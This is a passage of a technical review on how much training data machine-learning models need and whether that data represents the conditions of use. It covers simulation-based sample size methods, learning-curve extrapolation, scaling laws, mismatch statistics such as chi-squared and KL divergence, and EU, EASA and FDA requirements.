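The two packages' estimates differ almost fourfold in the first problem, although Shamsutdinova and colleagues call them comparable. Part of the wider range is explained by the methods' different targets, since ranking patients correctly takes less data than giving each one an accurate probability. When the simulated outcome followed a pattern that logistic regression could not represent, the estimates rose above 20,000. Machine-learning models needed 5 to 10 times as many patients on average. That figure is not fully independent support for van der Ploeg and colleagues, because the comparison includes their results.

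A simulated study is only as realistic as its artificial population. The standard populations in pmsims are simple, and researchers who want to test a machine-learning model have to supply some of the code. Current methods also work poorly with missing data and repeated measurements of the same patient, which are both common in hospital records.

### Good averages and unstable predictions

A model can be well calibrated on average even when the risk it predicts for a particular patient depends largely on who happened to be in the training set. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts complications in women with pre-eclampsia. The model has ten coefficients, for which pmsampsize calculates a minimum sample size of 456 women. The researchers simulated 1,000 studies of that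 size, trained a model in each and applied all of the models to the same 100,000 simulated women.

| Model trained on 456 women | Average S | Studies with S between 0.9 and 1.1 | Average 95% range of one woman's predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.89 | 36% | 25 percentage points |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 1.63 | 0% | 21 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.62 | 0% | 52 |
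| Gradient boosting, deep trees | 0.22 | 0% | 88 |

For logistic regression, the formula came close to its target on average, with a mean S of 0.89 against a target of 0.9. The average AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the true model. But only about a third of the studies produced a model with S close to 1. With a range of 25 points, a woman whose true risk is 50% might get 38% from one study's model and 62% from another's. Earlier researchers had suggested moving women to a specialist hospital at a risk of 50%, so her treatment could depend on which study had built the model.

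The shallow forests were slightly more stable than logistic regression, but their predictions were much too close to the average, as an S above 1 indicates. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tree-based methods, because a logistic equation generated the outcomes. Developers also tend to use shallower trees for gradient boosting (which builds each tree to correct the errors of those before it), so the last row probably exaggerates its instability.

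Training on more patients raises the chance that S falls between 0.85 and 1.15. With a form of logistic regression that shrinks the coefficients, that chance was 70% with 456 women and 90% with about 1,000. Stable predictions for individuals, or for small ethnic groups, may require many more.

A badly chosen measure can completely hide the problem. Net benefit measures the value of the treatment decisions a model leads to, adding for correct treatment and subtracting for unnecessary treatment. Models trained on only 75 women typically achieved about 90% of the true model's net benefit, but treating every woman without a model would have achieved 88%, because 68% of them had complications.

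### Trying to predict sufficiency from simple statistics

All of these methods require an estimate of how well the finished model will perform. Hatamian, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Statistical Effect Size on Model Performance*, tested whether a quick statistic could replace that estimate. They reasoned that if two classes differ strongly, a model should need fewer examples to tell them apart.

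They used two public data sets of about 45,000 to 49,000 people each. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other was to predict whether a bank customer would open a fixed-term deposit. They split the data into subsets of 500 people and calculated how far apart the classes were in each. For numerical features such as age, they used Cohen's d, the difference between the class averages divided by the standard deviation. For categorical features, they used an odds ratio. They averaged the results over all features. They also calculated the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the separation using all features together and accounts for correlations between them. Then they trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network on each subset.

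Neither statistic was much use for deciding how much data to collect. In the income data, the average effect size explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy and about 1% of the variation in how quickly error fell as the training set grew. The Mahalanobis distance predicted performance better, explaining about 10% of the variation in accuracy on the bank task, but in both data sets it failed to predict how quickly the models improved with more data.

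One reason is that an average over single features misses patterns that appear only in combination. Two features can each look useless alone and still identify the class perfectly together. The design also made a strong result unlikely, because subsets of 500 people from the same source differ mostly by chance, and their effect sizes varied far less than those of unrelated tasks would. The experiment is good evidence against using effect size to judge one sample of a data set against another, but much weaker evidence about whether effect size could separate easy tasks from hard ones. The expected strength of the signal does make a large difference in Riley's formula, where halving R² from 0.2 to 0.1 more than doubled the number of patients needed.

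## Predicting the gain from more data with learning curves

A developer who already has some data can plot a learning curve, which shows how a model's test error changes as the number of training examples grows. This doesn't require building an artificial population, as the simulation packages do. A curve that is still falling steeply suggests that more data of the same kind will help. The developer can also fit a formula to the curve to estimate how many examples the model would need to reach a given error rate.

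### Measuring and fitting the curve

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside a test set, then draw nested subsets of the remaining data, for instance 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 X-rays, with each subset containing the one before.
2. Train a fresh model on each subset and measure its error on the test set.
3. Repeat with different random draws and average the errors at each size, because one unusual draw can bend the curve.
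4. Fit the formula error(n) = a + b·n^(−c) to the averages, where n is the number of training examples.
5. Extend the fitted curve to larger values of n, or solve the formula for the n that gives the target error.

The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) recommends retuning the model's hyperparameters at every training set size. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how far each training step moves the parameters, and their best values can depend strongly on the amount of data. The review also recommends fitting the formula to some points of the curve and testing it on the others, since a formula can overfit a learning curve just as a model can overfit its data. It also helps to plot the curves of competing models. The curves can cross, so the best model on 1,000 examples may not be the best on 100,000.

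When researchers have very little data, every example they set aside for testing is one they can't use for training. Goedhart, Klausch and van de Wiel (2022), in *Estimation of Predictive Performance in High-Dimensional Data Settings using Learning Curves*, address this problem for medical studies with few patients and thousands of molecular measurements per patient. They split the data many times at several training sizes, fit a curve to the average AUC at each size, and use it to estimate the AUC at the full sample size. To calculate a lower confidence limit, they choose a training size large enough for the model to be nearly as good as the final one, but small enough to leave a useful test set.

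In the formula, a is the floor, which is the error that would remain with unlimited data from the same source. Wrong labels, images that even an expert could not classify, and patterns that the model cannot represent all raise the floor. A different model or better labels might lower it, but more examples will not.

The scale b sets the size of the error above the floor, which more data can reduce. The rate c sets how quickly that error shrinks as data is added. Halving the error above the floor takes four times as much data when c = 0.5 and sixteen times as much when c = 0.25.

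Suppose the fit for the pneumonia classifier gives a = 0.02, b = 2 and c = 0.5. With 40,000 images, n^(−0.5) is 1/200, so the error is 0.02 + 0.01, or 3%. With 4 million images the error is 2.1%. No number of images reaches 2%. (The formula would give an error of 202% for a single image, a reminder that it describes only part of the curve.)

### Small errors in the floor

Solving the formula for n gives n = (b/(target − a))^(1/c). The target is often close to the floor a, so a small mistake in a can change n greatly. If the true floor in the example is 0.025 instead of 0.02, with b and c unchanged, reaching 3% takes 160,000 images instead of 40,000.

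A developer may be unable to tell the two floors apart from measurements on small training sets, because b and c can shift to compensate. A curve with a = 0.025, b = 3.25 and c = 0.582 stays within 0.1 percentage points of the original between 1,000 and 8,000 images. Even with 10,000 test images, a measured error of 5% has a margin of about 0.4 points, which is too wide to distinguish the curves reliably. But only the original curve ever reaches an error of 2.5%, at 160,000 images.

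When the curve is flatter, a prediction that is off by the same amount misjudges the data needed by more. On the original curve, lowering the error rate from 3.0% to 2.9% takes another 9,400 images, while lowering it from 2.2% to 2.1% takes another 3 million.

### How well extrapolation works

Extrapolation can predict accuracy fairly well when the model and the source of data stay the same. In *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023) tested it on four text classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. They trained models on between 1% and 10% of each data set, fitted a combination of three formulas to the results, and predicted the accuracy of models trained on 55% to 100%. The predictions were off by about 0.9 percentage points on average.

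That test was fairly easy because accuracy changed little over the range the researchers predicted. By their criterion, the curves had flattened once the models had 19% to 51% of the data. When they estimated final accuracy from the point where each curve flattened, the estimates were 2.4 to 5.6 points away from the accuracy of a model trained on all the data. They doubt whether the method would work as well for harder tasks such as answering questions.

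Predicting how much data a target accuracy requires is much harder than predicting the accuracy that a given amount of data will produce. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Lucas, Acuna and colleagues, 2022) tested four formulas on an image classifier that needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When fitted to the results from 600,000 images, the formulas predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images needed to reach 67% were wrong by 120,000 to 310,000.

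The formula that predicts accuracy best can be the worst guide to how much data to collect. In predictions from a tenth of ImageNet, an arctangent curve was typically off by 3 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 24 for the power law. But the arctangent curve flattened too early, so a developer who relied on it would have collected about 4.5 million images to reach the 67% target, five times as many as needed. The power law tended to underestimate the data needed.

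Lucas and colleagues found two remedies for underestimating the amount of data needed. Developers can collect data in rounds, retraining the model and refitting the curve after each, or they can aim for a somewhat higher score than the real target. The researchers chose this correction to the target by simulating data collection on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and finding the smallest correction that would have met every target there. They then applied it to other data sets. The table shows the amount of data collected using the power law, divided by the amount needed. Each figure is the lowest ratio across all the targets tried, so a figure below 1 means the developer would have missed at least one target.

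| Data set and task | One round | Five rounds | One round, corrected | Five rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, classifying small photographs | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet, classifying photographs | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| VOC, locating objects | 1.08 | 1.10 | 6.42 | 2.03 |
| BDD100K, labelling regions of street scenes | 0.49 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes, mapping a car's surroundings | 0.58 | 0.94 | 24.58 | 1.07 |

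The correction is risky in a single round, where it would have led a developer to collect almost 25 times too much data for nuScenes. It worked well over five rounds, when the three formulas that tend to underestimate led to collecting 1.03 to 2.5 times the necessary data for every target. These figures come from a simulation that took each score from a curve measured in advance. Real collection would be noisier, and developers often change the model between rounds.

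When the starting data set is tiny, the power law often overestimates the data requirement instead. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, mostly started from about five images per class, using models already trained on other images. On logarithmic axes, error fell slowly at first, then followed the straight line of a power law. A formula fitted only to the slow part will predict that error keeps falling slowly as data is added. On three of their 16 classification data sets, the plain power law overestimated the requirement more than a thousandfold.

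The piecewise power law fits the early part of a learning curve with a curve and the rest with a straight line. Five points from the early part aren't enough to locate where the line begins, so a separate model predicts where it begins from the learning curves of other data sets. This reduced the average error in predicted performance from 9.2 to 5.8 points on the classification data sets, and from 3.6 to 2.4 points on ten object-detection data sets.

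The better formula alone did not reliably correct the estimates of how much data was needed. On a data set of aircraft photographs, the plain power law led to collecting about 40 times the data needed, and the piecewise version about 71 times. Jain and colleagues reduced this to about twice the data needed by limiting each round of collection to the range where the formula's uncertainty stayed within five points. Both groups' results suggest that a developer should use the first estimate to plan the next batch rather than the whole project.

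### A working tool

DataEval's *How to measure dataset sufficiency for image classification* demonstrates the procedure with a Python library for assessing data sets. The user supplies a model, a training set, a test set, code to train and test the model, and one or more performance measures. The example uses 2,500 training images and 500 test images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The software trains the model on ten amounts of data, from 25 to 2,500 images, repeats this five times from fresh starting parameters, and fits a curve to the results.

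Measured accuracy rises from 22.6% with 25 images to 83.4% with 322 and 93.7% with 2,500. The software estimates that 90% accuracy requires 1,001 images and 93% requires 4,177. For 99% it returns −1, which according to the guide means the current model is unlikely to reach that accuracy.

The model had already passed 93% with 2,500 images, but the fitted curve predicts that it needs 4,177. The curve gives 92.3% at 2,500 images, 1.4 points below the measured value, and only 93.2% at 5,000. With 500 test images, each measured accuracy near 93% has a margin of about two points, so a gap of this size is unsurprising. The −1 is even less reliable, because it depends on the fitted floor. LeNet-5, a similarly small network from 1998, exceeds 99% when trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, so the fitted floor is probably too high. DataEval users should compare the fitted curve with the measured points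 before acting on either kind of output.

### Curves that misbehave

The fitted formula assumes that error always falls as data grow and that each extra example helps less than the one before. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested these assumptions on 72 tabular data sets, using about two dozen kinds of model and 25 repetitions at each training size. About 14% of the curves showed a statistically significant violation of at least one assumption. A power law fitted these curves much worse than the others, typically with more than ten times the squared error.

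The problem was much more common in some models than in others. It affected 1.5% of curves for decision trees, 3% for random forests and 5% for logistic regression, but 28% for neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Putting all the input features on a common scale removed most of the problem for neural networks but did little for most other models. Yan and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might reduce the problem further.

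Plateaus are the easiest of these shapes to misread. A flat curve may mean the model can't improve any further, but some models improve very little until they have enough data to find the pattern, then improve suddenly. Goedhart and colleagues note that lasso regression, which discards weak predictors, can produce this kind of S-shaped curve. They recommend fitting the formula only to the part of the curve after the gains start to diminish. If the available data end before that point, they take it as a strong sign that the study needs more data before anyone builds a model.

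On some learning curves, error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as training data is added. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) gives the classic case of a linear classifier trained on about as many examples as it has input features. At that point the classifier has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise, and small errors in the data can cause huge errors in its coefficients. With more examples, the noise starts to average out. Deep neural networks can show a similar peak, called double descent. A developer who stopped collecting data while error was rising would wrongly conclude that more data was harmful.

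With dipping, error rises and never recovers. Loog and Viering give two conditions for this: the model cannot represent the true pattern, and training minimises something other than the error that the test measures. The second condition is common because most training procedures minimise a smoother substitute for the error rate, which is hard to minimise directly.

A small example shows how more data can increase error. Suppose half of all people tested are healthy and have a blood reading of 0, 49% are ill with a reading of 1, and 1% are ill with a reading of −100. A program codes "ill" as +1 and "healthy" as −1, fits a straight line by minimising squared error, and classifies people by whether the line is above or below zero at their reading. A training set of ten people usually contains no extreme reading, so the line separates 0 from 1 correctly. Averaged over all training sets of ten,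 the error is about 6%. With unlimited data, the extreme readings dominate the squared error and the line slopes down instead of up. The program then misses every patient with a reading of 1, and its error rises to 49%.

Dipping is probably more common in practice than peaking. Yan and colleagues found dipping in 7.1% of curves and peaking in 4.4%, though their test could have produced up to 5% false alarms. They do not know what caused most of the bad behaviour in real data.

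### Scaling laws for large models

Developers of large language models use learning curves with an extra term for the size of the model. These curves, called scaling laws, usually predict the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of text. With p parameters and d tokens of training data, the most common form is

L(p, d) = E + A/p^α + B/d^β,

where developers estimate E, A, B, α and β from smaller models. For a model of fixed size, this is the ordinary learning curve with a floor of E + A/p^α, a scale of B and a rate of β. A larger model therefore has a lower floor, but the part of the loss that comes from limited data stays the same.

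The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between p and d, since the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to p times d. With the best split, the reducible loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). If α and β were both 0.3, that power would be −0.15, and halving the reducible loss would take about 100 times the computation.

The formula has proved hard to fit. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little text.

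Poor tuning of small models seems to be one of the main reasons scaling laws are unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. With only four combinations of hyperparameters tried at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately. Small models are harder to tune. Only 8% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Bad tuning adds error unrelated to a small model's size or data, which distorts the curve. Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn that even with thorough tuning, small errors compound when developers extrapolate the loss to much larger models.

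An accurate prediction of loss may be a poor guide to how well the model will do a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined earlier results on 46 tasks, including answering questions and completing sentences. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a smooth, predictable curve as loss fell. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

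Small changes to the experiment could also alter the result. Two research groups trained models on the same collection of web text and tested them on common-sense questions. One group's models showed performance rising and falling, while the other's improved smoothly. The groups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another comparison, one of two training collections appeared better for answering questions about a passage when loss was measured on web text, but the other appeared better when loss was measured on computer code. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might make such predictions more reliable.

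The 2026 experiments on small models rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. A developer can therefore use loss to compare two designs. But the developer can't tell from this how accurate either model will be on a task once its loss falls below anything measured so far, and still has to test the finished model on the task itself.

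### New data and rare failures

A learning curve predicts the benefit of more data from the same source. Suppose extra images from hospitals A and B cut the classifier's error on standing patients from 2% to 1% but leave its error on bedside images at 12%. At A and B, where 10% of images come from the bedside, the average error falls from 3% to 2.1%, and the learning curve shows a clear improvement. At hospital C, where half the images come from the bedside, the error falls only from 7% to 6.5%.

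The prediction also no longer applies if the developer deliberately changes the mix of images. Collecting mostly bedside images might reduce the error at C much faster than the old curve implies. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that developers often do this when they seek more examples of a class on which the model performs poorly, but they leave the problem to future work.

Rare failures barely affect a curve of average error. If children make up 0.5% of the images and the classifier gets 40% of them wrong, they contribute 0.2 percentage points to an average error of 3%. Halving their error rate would lower the average by 0.1 points, well within the margin of error of about 0.3 points on a test set of 10,000 images. The curve could look flat while the classifier was still improving on children, or while it was getting worse. A developer can draw a separate curve for children if the test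 set contains enough of them, but no curve can show the error on a kind of input that never occurs in the data.

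## Checking that the data match the conditions of use

A learning curve measured at hospitals A and B cannot show whether their images resemble those at hospital C. To find out, an evaluator compares how often each kind of input occurs in the data with how often it will occur in use.

### Choosing the target

The comparison needs a target distribution, which states how often each kind of input will occur in the conditions of use. For the pneumonia classifier, it might give the ages of hospital C's patients, the share of images taken at the bedside and the makes of scanner. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, set out an order of preference for the source of the target:

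1. Records from real operation, if representative ones exist.
2. Data from representative reference simulations.
3. A standard distribution with a physical justification, such as a uniform or normal one.
4. Expert knowledge or existing standards for the field.

If none of these is available, the engineers mark the variable as undefined and investigate further. They always record where the target came from and why they chose it.

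The choice of target distribution is often the weakest step, because every later number only measures the distance from that target. Hospital C can count the images it took last year, but the count will be out of date if it opens a children's ward. The maker of a new type of aircraft has no flight records. A normal distribution is convenient, but it gives values more than four standard deviations from the average a probability of about one in 16,000, and real emergencies may be much more common.

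Engineers can also work out the operating conditions from recorded data, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes for aviation. According to the paper, the method provides evidence that the data are representative but does not establish every aspect of data quality. Recordings will match a description derived from them, so the engineers still need separate evidence that the recordings are typical of later flights.

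### Measuring the mismatch

For a variable such as age, the evaluator divides the range into bins. Let pᵢ be the target share of bin i, qᵢ its share of the data and n the number of examples. The chi-squared statistic is

χ² = n Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ.

The evaluator compares the χ² statistic with the values that chance would produce if the data came from the target distribution. With four bins, only 5% of such samples would give a χ² above 7.81, so an evaluator using the usual 5% threshold rejects the match if χ² is higher than that. The calculation is reliable only if the target distribution implies at least about five examples in every bin.

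The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the data contain very little of something that the target makes common. Cramér's V, in the form used to compare one data set with a fixed target, is

V = √(χ² / n).

Suppose the evaluator compares the ages of adult patients in the data with those at hospital C:

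| Age | Target share | Share of data | Part of χ², 1,000 images | Part of χ², 40,000 images | Part of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 20% | 21% | 0.50 | 20.0 | −0.00976 |
| 40–59 | 30% | 31% | 0.33 | 13.3 | −0.00984 |
| 60–79 | 35% | 34% | 0.29 | 11.4 | 0.01015 |
| 80 and over | 15% | 14% | 0.67 | 26.7 | 0.01035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 1.79 | 71.4 | 0.00090 |

The same proportions pass the chi-squared test easily with 1,000 images and fail by a wide margin with 40,000. Any data set with these proportions and more than about 4,400 images would fail. The test checks whether the data could have come from exactly the target distribution. Real data almost never do, so a large enough sample can fail even when the differences are too small to matter. Conversely, a data set of only 50 images could pass with a V of 0.39, over nine times the mismatch in the table.

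D and V depend only on the proportions, so both data sets have the same values, D = 0.0009 and V = 0.042. When the data are close to the target, V² is about twice D, because each term of D is then roughly (pᵢ − qᵢ) + (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/2pᵢ and the differences pᵢ − qᵢ add up to zero. In the table, V² is 0.00179 and 2D is 0.00180.

To turn these numbers into a judgement, Stefani and colleagues propose the following scale:

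| Rating | D | V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

They describe these limits as engineering guidance. The two columns are not equally strict. For close matches, a D of 0.05 corresponds to a V of about 0.32, so a data set could be close to "Excellent" on one measure and "Poor" on the other.

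Empty bins cause a more serious problem for D, which becomes infinite if the data contain no examples of something in the target. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving each empty bin a share of one in a million. If 5% of hospital C's patients are children and the data include none, D is then 0.49, or "Poor". A share of one in a thousand would make D just under 0.15, or "Good", and one in a billion would make it 0.84, or "Fail". V can be calculated without choosing a share for empty bins, and here it is 0.23, or "Moderate".

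None of these ratings measures how much a mismatch affects the model's errors. Hospitals A and B take 10% of their images at the bedside, compared with half at C, which gives a V of 0.8 and a D of 0.51. Both values are rated as failures, and the classifier's error rate does rise from 3% to 7%. If A and B instead took 10% of their images in the afternoon and C took half, the ratings would be the same, but the error rate would probably barely change.

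### Training a classifier to tell the data sets apart

The measures above usually compare one variable at a time, and someone has to choose the variables. An evaluator who has real examples from the conditions of use can train a classifier to find the differences instead. The procedure, known as a classifier two-sample test, has three steps:

1. Take equal numbers of images from the data set and from hospital C, and label each with its source.
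2. Train a classifier on some of these images to predict the source.
3. Measure its accuracy on the rest.

If the two sources have the same distribution, no classifier can tell them apart with better than 50% accuracy on average. With 1,000 held-back images, accuracy would exceed about 52.6% by chance only 5% of the time.

The accuracy also indicates how large the difference is. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of one half plus a quarter of Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. For the age groups in the table, that is 51%. For bedside images, it is 70%, because a classifier that attributes every bedside image to C and every other image to A and B correctly classifies half of C's images and 90% of the others.

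A classifier trained to tell the two sources apart can detect differences that checking each variable separately would miss. For example, half the images in each source might show children and half might come from the bedside machine, but that machine might have taken none of the images of children in the data and all of those at hospital C. Age and machine would each match, but the classifier could learn to tell the sources apart by how the two variables are combined.

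However, the classifier can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with medicine. If hospital C prints a small logo in the corner of every image, the accuracy could reach 100% even if the patients and machines are the same. The evaluator therefore has to find out which features the classifier relies on, and may need to mask some and repeat the test. An accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the data match, since the classifier may be too simple or have too few examples to find a real difference. In very large samples, even 50.5% can be statistically significant, so the evaluator should consider the accuracy itself as well as its significance.

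### A test on collision-avoidance data

Stefani and colleagues applied D and V to data from two experimental neural networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. HCAS recommends turns, and VCAS recommends climbing or descending. The data were 1.97 million rows from simulated encounters, each starting about 55 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. About 30 seconds before that point, the simulated aircraft automatically followed the network's advice.

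These were verification data, used to check the finished networks, so the results cannot show whether the networks had enough training data. The data also came from earlier experiments that were not designed to be representative. The researchers assumed the target distributions because collecting real flight records or running dedicated simulations would have taken too long for a demonstration of the method. They chose normal distributions for relative altitude and the aircraft's own vertical speed, and uniform distributions for the remaining variables. They used 20 bins for the other aircraft's speed and 100 for every other variable.

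| Variable | Bins filled | D | Published V | V implied by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 (Fail) | 0.1682 (Good) | |
| VCAS: own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.5507 (Fail) | 0.2357 (Moderate) | |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (Excellent) | 0.0013 (Excellent) | 0.02 |
| HCAS: range to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.0236 (Excellent) | 0.0212 (Excellent) | 0.22 |
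| HCAS: bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 (Fail) | 0.2782 (Moderate) | |
| HCAS: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 (Fail) | 0.5563 (Fail) | |
| HCAS: other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.0444 (Excellent) | 0.0202 (Excellent) | 0.30 |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 (Excellent) | 0.0060 (Excellent) | 0.06 |

Data can fill most of the bins and still be distributed differently from the target, as they are for relative altitude. The data cover almost 90% of the bins between 2,800 feet below and 2,800 feet above, but most rows have altitude differences of 500 feet or less, while the target spreads encounters much more widely. However, Stefani and colleagues accept that real encounters also cluster at small altitude differences, so the "Fail" partly reflects an unrealistic target.

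The excellent match for time to closest approach is also weak evidence. This time decreases at a steady rate, so a simulator that records at fixed intervals will produce a nearly uniform distribution even if it repeats the same encounter thousands of times. Even this variable failed the chi-squared test at every number of bins the researchers tried, which is why they stopped using the test.

The published values of V don't fit the formula printed in the study. The last column of the table was recalculated from the published figures and isn't in the study. It uses the rule that V² is about twice D for close matches, so it covers only the four variables with a small D. For range, V should be about 0.22, ten times the published figure. For time to closest approach, the published figures are about 10 times too small in HCAS and 15 times too small in VCAS.

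The chi-squared results point to the same problem. With 1.97 million rows, a V of 0.0013 means a χ² of 3.3. With 100 bins, the test rejects data only when χ² exceeds about 123, so the VCAS time should have passed easily. However, the study reports that it failed by many orders of magnitude.

One possible explanation is that the researchers also divided by the number of degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one), which their discussion of V mentions but their formula omits. With 100 bins, this would make V about ten times smaller, which fits the figures for range and the HCAS time but does not fully explain those for the other aircraft's speed or the VCAS time.

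The "Good" rating for relative altitude is therefore unreliable. If its V is also ten times too small, the correct value is about 1.7, a clear "Fail". The same correction would probably change the "Moderate" ratings for vertical speed and bearing to "Fail" too, and range would fall from "Excellent" to "Moderate". The published value for relative altitude, 0.1682, is also doubtful for another reason. Under the printed formula, it would mean that no altitude band's share of the data differed from its target share by more than 8.4 percentage points. Yet a normal target with its limits at three standard deviations would put only 41% of encounters within 500 feet of level, where most of the data lie.

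Correcting V would not change the outcome for the four variables that failed on D, because all four have empty bins, and Stefani and colleagues require at least one example in every bin before they consider D or V. The correction does undermine their conclusion that the two measures agree on every variable with no empty bins, since the variable range would be "Excellent" on D but only "Moderate" on V.

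### What regulators require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. It sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". The data must also reflect the particular setting in which people will use the system, so a developer selling to hospital C could not rely on images from hospitals A and B without considering how C differs.

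These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. According to *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, from SCL, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. A classifier sold as part of an X-ray machine would probably fall under the later date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the rules will cover stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, published by the law firm Kennedys before the law was adopted, noted that the proposed delay would not change what Articles 9 to 15 require.

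The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has more detailed guidance for aircraft. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to define how complete and representative their training, validation and test data must be, and to record where the data came from. Applicants then have to check that the data follow the distribution specified for the inputs, and that the test set covers the whole operational design domain. For simple operating variables, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, including chi-squared. It also wants the system to monitor, once in service, whether its inputs stay within the specified range and distribution. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a research project funded under the EU's Horizon Europe programme, includes a grid to help developers choose methods for checking completeness and representativeness.

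Stefani and colleagues point out that EASA's concept paper sets no numerical thresholds, so they had to propose their own. The concept paper is also guidance rather than law. In November 2025, EASA responded to the AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, but its summary of the proposal gives no figure for representativeness. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published a proposed new issue of the concept paper, which adds other AI techniques and more advanced automation, and took comments on it until 12 August. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still listed representativeness among the things developers must control when they collect and select data.

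In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI systems that count as medical devices. It had authorised about 1,450 of them by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The most detailed request for information about data comes in a draft guidance document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is not binding. It asks manufacturers to explain how their training and test data represent the intended patients, including:

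- the severity and subtypes of disease, and patients' other conditions
- age, sex, race, ethnicity, height and weight
- the equipment, settings and hospitals that produced the data
- the distribution of the data across these characteristics, with separate results for subgroups.

Manufacturers who lack some of this information should explain why and justify using the data without it. The FDA also wants test data to come from different hospitals than the training data. A model can learn the peculiarities of a hospital or scanner, and a test set with the same peculiarities won't reveal this.

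The FDA draft suggests, as an example, that data from at least three geographically diverse American hospitals or health systems may be appropriate for validating a device. Those three could still differ greatly from hospital C, and the draft sets no limit on how much the data may differ from the patients. A separate FDA document on planned changes to AI devices says test data should typically represent the intended patients, but the passage quoted by the law firm King & Spalding gives no threshold either. In practice, developers have to choose their own limits and persuade the regulator that those limits are strict enough.

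### Too few examples of a small group

Data can match the conditions of use and still contain too few examples of a small group. Suppose a test set of 2,000 images has the same mix as hospital C, where 0.5% of images show patients with a lung transplant. Only ten of the test images then show such patients. Even if the classifier gets all ten right, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for these patients is 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 300 images of transplant patients with no failures, and a test set with hospital C's mix would need 60,000 images to include that many.

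Measures of mismatch barely change when a small group is missing entirely from the data. With no transplant patients, V is 0.07 and D is 0.04 (using the one-in-a-million rule for empty bins), and both count as "Excellent". A check for empty bins would catch the gap only if transplant patients had their own bin.

Weighting the data does not solve the problem either, and it cannot help at all when a group has no examples. Of 40,000 images from hospitals A and B, 4,000 come from the bedside. If a developer gives each bedside image a weight of 5 and each of the other 36,000 images a weight of 5/9, bedside images make up half the total weight, matching their share at hospital C. But the developer still has only 4,000 bedside images, and the uneven weights make an average over the whole set less precise. Statisticians estimate the effective number of examples by dividing the square of the summed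 weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 14,400 here.

Developers therefore need a minimum number of examples for each important group as well as a limit on the overall mismatch, even if that means including more transplant patients than a representative sample would. The subgroup results that the FDA requests would show a shortage, as long as manufacturers report the number of patients and the margin of error for each group.

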